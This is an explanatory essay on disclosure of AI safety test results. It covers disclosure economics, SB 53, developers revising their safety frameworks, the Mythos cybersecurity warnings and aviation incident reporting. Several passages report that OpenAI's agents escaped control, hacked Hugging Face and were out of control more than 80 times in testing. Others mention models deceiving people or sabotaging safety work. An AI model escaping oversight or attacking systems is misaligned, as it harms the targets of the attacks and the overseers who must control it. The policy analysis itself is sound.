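| Publishing costs $25,000 | Middling and weak | $30,000 |
| Half of developers never ran the test | Middling and weak | $42,000 |
| Three-quarters of hospitals don't notice the omission | Middling and weak | $45,000 on average |

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If publishing costs $25,000, the strong developer still publishes and keeps $65,000. The middling developer would keep only $15,000, so it stays silent, as does the weak one. For an AI developer, publishing might lead to a lawsuit that uses the result as evidence, provoke a reaction from a rival, or help criminals learn which attacks work.

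In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered observers who can't tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. Suppose a hospital would pay a developer $90,000 if it knew the test results were strong, $40,000 if middling and $20,000 if weak, but half of all developers never ran the test. Out of every six developers, three are untested and worth the average of $50,000, and the other three have one result of each kind. Only the developer with the strong result publishes. The hospital can't tell which of the other five never tested, so it pays each of them (3 × 50,000 + 40,000 + 20,000) / 5, or $42,000. By staying silent, the middling developer gets $2,000 more than it would by publishing, and the weak developer gets more than twice as much.

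This protection shrinks as more developers test. If just a tenth of developers hadn't tested, the middling developer would publish and the weak developer would get $27,500.

Finally, the hospital may not notice that a result is missing. Someone who has never heard of pre-mitigation testing won't miss it in a system card. In the table, three-quarters of hospitals pay any silent developer the full average, and the rest are suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found similar behaviour in a laboratory game where one player could reveal or withhold a number. Players tended to withhold low numbers, and the people guessing the withheld numbers weren't suspicious enough.

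A duty to disclose solves all of these problems when the developer already has a result, but a developer can still decide not to run the evaluation.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Now suppose a developer doesn't know how good its safeguards are until it runs a test costing $5,000, and the hospital can't see whether the developer has run one.

If the law makes developers publish any result they have, a developer that tests will earn $90,000, $40,000 or $20,000, depending on the result. That averages $50,000, or $45,000 after the $5,000 cost of the test. A developer that doesn't test has nothing to publish. The hospital knows that the law forbids hiding a result, so it assumes that a developer that publishes nothing hasn't tested, and pays it $50,000. No developer tests, because testing lowers its average earnings by $5,000.

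Without the law, developers would start testing. If the hospital pays $50,000 when no result is published, a developer can test in secret, publish a strong result and hide any other. It would earn $63,300 on average, or $58,300 after paying for the test. Once the hospital comes to expect testing, the results unravel as before, and each developer ends up with $45,000 on average. The duty to disclose therefore leaves developers $5,000 better off on average, because it protects them from the suspicion that they are hiding something, but the hospital knows less.

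Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite argued in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose can lead sellers to test less. Others have since made the same argument, including Friehe and Schulte (2026). Steven Shavell pointed out in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that less testing isn't always a loss. A seller that can hide bad results may test too much, because the results can raise its revenue but not lower it. If a test only changes the price, skipping it saves society money.

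A safety evaluation can prevent harm, because a developer that finds a weakness can fix it. Suppose a third of models have weak safeguards, and finding the weakness in one of them prevents $60,000 of harm to strangers. Testing a model is then worth $20,000 to the public on average and costs $5,000, but a developer that cares only about the price its model sells for still won't run the test.

A disclosure duty is unlikely to end testing altogether, because AI developers need results to improve their products and many of their staff care about what the tests find. If the theory is right, developers would cut the tests most likely to embarrass them, such as a long attempt to elicit the most harmful behavior from a model without safeguards.

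A duty to test changes the outcome because the developer can no longer claim ignorance. In the example, the developer pays the $5,000 whatever it does, and the hospital knows that a result exists. Even if no law requires publication, the hospital will again take silence as a sign of a bad result. But a company can comply by running an easy test, so the rule also has to specify how thorough the test must be.

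California's SB 53 imposes a disclosure duty but only a weak testing duty, because each developer decides which tests to promise in its own framework. A developer that promises fewer tests will have fewer results to summarise. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to a real duty to test, because it also covers the quality of the tests.

### What developers leave out

As of 2025, leading developers rarely disclosed safety results for their models both before and after mitigation. Their methods had little in common, and many of the results were too vague for policymakers to use. When a pre-mitigation figure is missing, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company withheld it or never measured it. Dye's model assumes this same uncertainty, which lets a company with a bad figure pass for one that has none.

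The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure. University researchers use it to score AI companies on how many of 100 pieces of information they disclose, including details about training data, computing power, risk tests and how the finished model is used. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

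These averages aren't fully comparable. In 2023 the team scored ten companies on what they had already made public. In 2024 it asked companies to send in reports, and the 14 that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Much of the rise in 2024 therefore came from companies answering a direct request. For 2025 the team rewrote many of the criteria and scored 13 companies, including Chinese ones for the first time. It had to collect the information itself for six of the 13, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

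Changes in the list of companies can't explain the whole fall, because individual companies' scores fell too. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter criteria may account for some of this, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores.

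Dye's explanation doesn't work for training compute, because every developer knows roughly how much it used. Either publishing the figure must harm the developer or readers must not mind when it is missing. Wan and colleagues think the incentives to disclose are weak. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, which they take as a sign that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

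Companies were fairly willing to publish safety test results, but they explained little about their methods and rarely gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge whether a score was inflated.

The index covers much more than safety, and a company can score badly on it while testing its models thoroughly. All three editions came before SB 53 took effect, so they can't measure the effect of a legal duty. Still, publicity and an annual ranking didn't produce the full disclosure that unravelling theory predicts.

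### How developers revise their promises

A developer can also reduce its duties under SB 53 later by editing its framework. The law requires the developer to justify any material change, but the justification can be quite general.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of each change a reader could learn from the developer's own explanation. He collected the public versions he could find of twelve developers' frameworks. These 43 documents included some that had replaced an earlier file under the same version number. Seven developers had published more than one version. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and noted whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who must act, or what must be done after a bad result.

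Developers published an explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and for each one Zhu asked whether someone who read only the explanation would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. By this strict standard, 252 of the changes (64%) were not disclosed. For 134 of those, the explanation at least mentioned the general type of commitment, for instance by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. The other 118, or 30% of the 392, also failed Zhu's lenient standard, which requires only such a general mention.

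| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
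| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation | No explanation |

The 64% figure excludes xAI, which explained none of its four revisions. If all 88 of xAI's changes count as unexplained, the figures rise to 71% on the strict standard and 43% on the lenient one.

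Developers weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. The share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, though, since a company might add a promise to publish a summary and drop a promise to run a test.

Developers were also less open about changes that made them look worse. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Changes in the same document usually aren't independent, but if they were, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

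Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new definition gave no number and referred only to "historical rates". The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

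Anthropic was the only developer to publish marked-up versions showing every edit. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In its explanation of that revision, Anthropic discussed at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

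A careful reader could find most of these changes by comparing the two documents, which is how Zhu found them. Comparison is sometimes harder because developers replaced nine files, two of them with material changes, without giving them a new version number. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate document on legal compliance, so readers can see that document's list of changes but can't check it against those versions.

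Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose. Staff who write an explanation may just be more interested in the new commitments they have worked on. He also doesn't measure testing itself, so a developer may have kept running a test after it stopped promising to.

The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. The researcher made the first pass with a Claude model, then settled disputed cases using rules he had written. The reliability checks also used Claude models, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote several of the frameworks, which creates a possible conflict of interest, although the results are not especially favorable to Anthropic.

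Ratings from two other Claude models mostly matched his on whether a commitment had become weaker. They matched less well on whether an explanation had fully identified a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.667. On a sample of 50 commitments, the models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with his 58%, so the broad result holds. The rate also falls from 64% to 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

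The study found no sign so far that making promises legally binding leads developers to weaken them. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions finished before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 72% in later ones. The duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made explanations more complete, since the share of changes that explanations failed to identify rose from 60% to 67%. Both comparisons rest on too few revisions to show much about cause.

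### Anthropic and the British testers

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

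Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This explains why British customers couldn't use the model, but it doesn't directly explain why British testers couldn't examine it.

A fuller explanation appeared about three weeks later, when it became public that the White House had asked for US officials to test new models first. Citing Politico, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment.

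Government pressure looks like a better explanation than fear of a bad result. The Trump administration had imposed an export ban on the previous generation of Mythos over the summer, after officials worried that users could get around its safeguards, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful about foreign access. But it isn't clear whether the White House made its request before Anthropic decided. The British institute received OpenAI's Astra but not Mythos 5.1 that week. That would fit the official's account if US testers had finished with Astra first, but none of the reports settles whether they had.

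The case also shows that observers can infer less from a developer's silence when it could have an innocent reason. In August, a developer that kept a model from British testers would have looked as if it had something to hide. Once people knew about the White House request, the same decision was much weaker evidence of that, and a developer that did fear the result could have used the request as an excuse.

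On 12 October the British government said the institute would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Because British testing is voluntary, the developers broke no rule by holding models back, and the episode isn't evidence about the effects of disclosure duties.

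### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. OpenAI denies it.

The first accusation came in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework called for extra protection against a high-risk model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without this protection. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

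OpenAI also said that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff while it worked on better methods. Any company whose safeguards depend on a test result has some reason not to hurry to improve the test, because a better one might show that the model needs expensive protection. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed for this reason.

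The second accusation, in September, was about missing results. In May, OpenAI had published the framework it uses to comply with the law, saying it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

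OpenAI had assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework instead, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for hacking risk. A company trying to hide bad results would be unlikely to publish that rating. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that drew wide attention that summer when OpenAI's agents escaped. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assessed this risk and left out the result, or didn't assess it in the way it had promised. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance.

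In February, the office of California's attorney general, which enforces SB 53, wouldn't say whether it was investigating. In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI over the summer's hacking incidents. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

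SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Late changes to the bill had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, has called the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

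OpenAI therefore disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a legal duty under SB 53. This is weak evidence of unravelling, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have made it public even if OpenAI had stayed silent. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Incidents that outsiders haven't noticed are a better test of a company's openness. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and the larger one may include minor lapses or cases that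 OpenAI was still investigating. If the counts are comparable, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of the incidents.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state's complaint dismisses OpenAI's posts about the attack as "self-serving" and claims that the company's earlier assurances about its safeguards misled the public. If the state wins on that point, other developers' lawyers may well advise them to publish less about their safeguards, except where a law requires disclosure.

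## Does it matter whether the public or only a regulator sees the results?

Officials often know more about an AI model than the public does. California officials, for example, apparently know more about OpenAI's incidents. Officials and the public can also act on what they know in different ways.

Members of the public can stop using a developer's products, protest, look for mistakes in its tests, or sue. A regulator can examine material that would be dangerous to publish, such as a model's harmful answers, and keep it secret. If the regulator has the legal power, it can also order the developer to make changes.

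The best evidence for publishing results comes from American water utilities, which had fewer violations once they had to report them to customers as well as regulators. Publication also lets journalists and academics check the results, and they may notice a problem that a regulator misses because it is understaffed or too friendly with the industry.

A regulator's main advantage is that it can see more detail than the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different recipients different information. Developers would tell only governments how they train their models. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in keeping its training methods from rivals.) Developers would share test results, incidents and safeguards with governments, selected outside experts and any other developers that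 contribute information of their own. Even this more widely shared material would be risky to publish, because some of the biology results would cover how well a model can identify the most dangerous pathogens that someone could realistically obtain.

Kolt and colleagues write that a government office needs secure storage, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially before it can use such reports. An office that lacks independence may come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call *regulatory capture*. The government institutes that test AI models face a mild form of this risk because developers give them access voluntarily and might withhold their next model from an institute that embarrassed them.

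### How publication can help attackers

Security researchers already have a routine for dangerous information. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker in private and waits about 90 days before publishing. The maker needs this head start because defence takes longer than attack. Both sides have to find the flaw, but the attacker then only has to write a program that exploits it, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it.

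Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI is eroding defenders' head start. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI has cut the time this takes from days or weeks to hours. The paper models a laboratory that decides who gets a powerful new AI system and when. If everyone gets it at once, attackers and defenders both improve, but the attackers' task is still shorter. If nobody gets it, nothing changes. Defenders do best when they get it first, because their benefit depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities, not on how capable both sides are.

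The numbers behind this finding come from a panel of language models that estimated how fast each side would work, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The finding is also about access to an AI system rather than to test results, but publishing a detailed test result can raise the same problem. If a developer's system card includes a working jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed, every reader can use it.

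### When a warning also tells a rival something

Rival developers also read safety warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models what happens when a warning that helps defenders also gives a competitor reason to think it is falling behind.

Laboratory A has tested its model and found verifiable evidence of a danger, such as the model's ability to break into widely used software. It can publish a warning or stay silent. If it warns, defenders fix the software. Laboratory B, a rival, then decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up its research. Although the warning doesn't describe A's progress, B treats it as a hint about that progress because advanced projects produce dangerous results more often.

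In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects produce a dangerous result, and 70% of those belong to advanced laboratories. If A is advanced, B gains 10 from speeding up, because it may still catch up. If A isn't, B gains nothing. Either way, B loses 3 by speeding up, and another 3 if the danger is confirmed, because an accident would hurt B too. Once the danger is confirmed, B will therefore speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced.

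A loses 3 from being chased if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose. It also loses between 0 and 12 from preparing a warning, with every value equally likely. In return, A gains 0.75 from the lower risk of an accident that would harm it, plus whatever outsiders offer for warnings, such as good publicity or a subsidy.

Suppose this outside reward is 3.25, so that a warning brings A 4 in total. If advanced laboratories warned as readily as the others, 70% of warnings would come from them and B would speed up every time. That would hurt advanced laboratories most, so more of them would stay silent, and the advanced share of warnings would fall. If it fell below 60%, B would stop speeding up and the advanced laboratories would start warning again. The advanced share therefore settles at exactly 60%, where B doesn't mind either way, and B speeds up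 after 60.6% of warnings. (The two figures are close only by coincidence.)

At that rate, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1.82 from being chased, so it warns only if the warning costs less than 2.18 to prepare. A less advanced one expects to lose 0.61, so it warns at any cost up to 3.39. If the warning costs 3, only the less advanced laboratory will publish it, even if both have the same evidence. Of the laboratories with dangerous results, 18% of advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones.

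A bigger reward persuades more laboratories of both kinds to warn, but it has a proportionally larger effect on the advanced ones. B responds by speeding up more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to bring their share of the warnings back to 60%. Someone monitoring the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories as before, and could easily miss that rivals were speeding up more often.

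In the example, defenders who act on a warning cut the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, while the rival, B, adds 4 if it speeds up. Public warnings therefore reduce the risk if B speeds up after fewer than 75% of them. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%.

| What laboratories can or must do | Outside reward | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
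|---|---|---|---|
| Warn in public | 0 | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| Warn in public | 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| Warn in public | 3.25 | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| Warn in public | 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Warn in public or in confidence | 3.25 | 8.3% | −0.159 |
| Warn only in confidence | 3.25 | No public warnings | −0.125 |
| Must publish every dangerous result | None | 100% | +0.200 |
| Must report every dangerous result in confidence | None | No public warnings | −0.400 |

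The first five rows come from Ding, and the last three apply his formulas to other cases. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public one, so it cuts the risk by 2 points instead of 3, but the rival does not learn of it.

With no outside reward, warnings always reduce the risk in this model. Issuing a warning burdens a laboratory and leads its rival to chase it, so the laboratory warns only if it expects defenders to remove more risk than the rival adds. A modest reward helps further by prompting warnings that laboratories would otherwise have withheld, but a large one also prompts warnings that do more harm than good. This reasoning assumes that the same accident would harm both laboratories, and it fails if most of the victims are outsiders whom neither laboratory cares about.

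Adding a confidential channel reduces the racing because advanced laboratories can now report without warning the public. If B often sped up after public warnings, all advanced laboratories would report in confidence and only less advanced ones would warn in public, so B would have no reason to speed up. In the example, B speeds up after only 8.3% of public warnings, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so in confidence, and laboratories of both kinds report more than before.

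The last two rows matter most for disclosure laws. If the law requires laboratories to publish every dangerous result, advanced laboratories can't withhold theirs, so 70% of the warnings come from them and B always speeds up. The risk then rises by 0.2 points. If the law instead requires laboratories to share the results with defenders in confidence, the risk falls by 0.4 points. Both figures assume that the law doesn't lead laboratories to test less.

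Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, and different numbers can reverse the conclusion. If a rival that speeds up added only 2 points of risk, public warnings would reduce the risk no matter how often the rival sped up. Ding's model also assumes that defenders act on every warning. Its warnings are about a danger rather than how well a safeguard works, so we can learn little from it about a post-mitigation score such as 3 in 100. It fits a high pre-mitigation score better, because that suggests a capable AI system.

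Ding's model also conflicts with Kolt and colleagues' proposal that developers share evidence of dangerous abilities with one another, because in the model other developers are the readers most likely to respond by speeding up. Removing the sender's name might help, but Kolt and colleagues admit that readers could sometimes guess it from the tests. With so few frontier developers, guessing would often be easy.

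### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's main real-world example is a warning from 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model to the general public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first.

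In the announcement, Anthropic described some flaws that already had patches, such as one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. For many of the others, it published only a *cryptographic hash*, a string of characters that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. Attackers therefore learned that such flaws existed but not where to find them.

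Defenders did act, though more slowly than Ding's model assumes. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patches. The 90-day waiting period had barely begun and Anthropic had probably not counted every patch, but a few maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Much of this work relied on private access to the model, so it doesn't show how much a public warning achieves alone.

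On the day Anthropic announced its new model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected those discussions. If so, confidential discussions had led officials to act by the day the public learned of the model.

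The public had more trouble interpreting the warning. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic claimed, and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Early users had mixed results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the model found one minor bug in Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, along with several false alarms. At Palo Alto Networks, a security company using Mythos and two other models, about 30% of the models' findings were false at first.

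Other readers may have underreacted. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, wrote that mainstream newspapers mostly covered Mythos as cybersecurity news and didn't connect it to the general pace of AI progress. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded from the public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So the warning was largely justified, but outsiders took two months to establish this.

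It isn't clear that the warning made any rival speed up, and Ding accepts that the public record can't settle the question. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests he saw it as an advertisement for Anthropic's progress. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security professionals access to its models capable of hacking. But that programme had existed since February, and helping defenders isn't the kind of racing Ding means. OpenAI was also finishing a similar model on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic also published the model's benchmark scores, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning.

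Ding has better evidence that developers react to news of a rival's progress in general. OpenAI reported that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. However, those rumours were not about safety.

### Fifty years of confidential reports in aviation

Confidential reporting has a much longer record in aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

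NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then agreed to pay NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report incidents voluntarily. NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules, so people have less to fear from telling it about a mistake. Its analysts remove anything that could identify the person, send an alert to whoever could fix the problem, and put the most useful reports in a public database.

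Reports have risen from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally exceed 10,000 a month. This suggests that people in aviation trust the system, but it can't show whether flying has become safer, because more reports could mean more incidents, more flights or more willingness to report. A fall is also ambiguous. When reports to a smaller programme for charter operators dropped in 2025, the foundation that runs it suggested that safety might have improved, but warned that employees might have stopped taking part, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025).

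Rule changes are slightly better evidence. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, and to later work on collision warnings and pilot fatigue. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280. But NASA is describing its own programme, and it accepts that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

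A lack of money has also limited what NASA could do with the reports. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997, although it was receiving record numbers of reports. About ten part-time experts were reviewing them.

The aviation incident reporting system doesn't rely on reputation, because nobody outside it learns who made the mistake. If it makes flying safer, it does so by letting other people learn from incidents. AI developers could benefit in the same way if one company's report helped another avoid a similar failure. But the system provides no evidence that confidential disclosure makes an organisation work harder on its own safeguards. It also depends on having so many possible reporters that a report without a name is hard to trace.

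### What changes if the regulator can't or won't act?

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The FAA already had enough information to see the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls there through one of several confidential reporting systems.

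The FAA mostly examined close calls one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Managers often discouraged reports because the reports "made the facility look bad". *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA. An automatic system had flagged 874 events around the airport over three years, and the FAA classified none of them as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. Their superiors did neither, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation.

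The FAA regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control, so acting on these reports would have meant admitting faults in its own operation. A government that both promotes its AI industry and tests the industry's models may face a similar conflict.

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB published an urgent recommendation to close part of the helicopter route when planes were using the runway involved in the collision. The FAA removed that part from its charts three days later. This isn't a fair test of publicity, since the collision had just killed 67 people. But the NTSB evidently thought secrecy was part of the problem, because it later recommended a public database of close encounters. Some people who could have reduced the danger hadn't known about it. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been triggering airliners' collision alarms, it changed its procedures.

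The career-concerns example gives a rough idea of how strongly a regulator has to respond. A developer whose rough test results are public makes an effort of 0.45. With a regulator that sees a better test, effort would be 0.675 if the regulator rewarded and penalised the developer as strongly as the public does, but 0.0675 if it responded only a tenth as strongly. To match the effort under public results, the regulator would have to respond at least two-thirds as strongly as the public.

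Ding's example shows the same weakness. A system that accepts only confidential reports doesn't lower the risk at all if nobody acts on them. Confidential reporting would still help as an addition to public warnings, because advanced laboratories could collect the reward of 3.25 without alerting their rival. The rival would then speed up after only 25% of public warnings, and the risk would fall by 0.094 points instead of 0.024. But outsiders would be rewarding laboratories for reports that nobody used, and they would probably stop before long.

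In the United States, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials act on what they learn about AI models. The executive order of 2 June 2026 has the National Security Agency run secret tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority". But *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior to Frontier* argues that the review is mandatory in practice because no developer would dare to refuse.

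If the second view is right, officials have considerable power over developers, but the public can't see how they use it. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that when the Commerce Department announced its own testing agreements in May, the administration gave no details of the agreements or of any restrictions that might follow from a bad result. If a developer releases a model after such a review, the public can't tell whether the testers found nothing, found a danger that the developer then fixed, or found one and let the release go ahead. The release therefore gives customers little reason to trust the model more, and passing the review does little for the developer's reputation.

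A tester without legal power can still publish its conclusions and leave out the dangerous details. Britain's AI Security Institute had private access to Mythos Preview and reported that the model was a step up from earlier ones, in an evaluation reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute also reported that it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Both findings could help a bank decide how urgently to update its software, without helping a criminal much.

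## Which forms of disclosure are hardest to satisfy without real safeguards?

In the United States, a developer can meet most of its disclosure duties with a good score on a test it wrote itself. Regulators could make this harder by changing who sets the test, how much the tester can see, or what the developer must report alongside the score. All of these changes have drawbacks, and some only work if a bad result seriously hurts the developer.

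### Tests the developer hasn't seen

A developer that knows the 100 requests in a biology test can train its model to refuse those requests. If it knows only that the test will cover biology, it has to make the model safer on biology in general. This is the usual argument for keeping tests secret, but *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) showed that secrecy can also backfire.

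Lazear compares a test to police on a road too long for them to watch every mile. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, but they will speed the whole way if the fine is small and there are few police.

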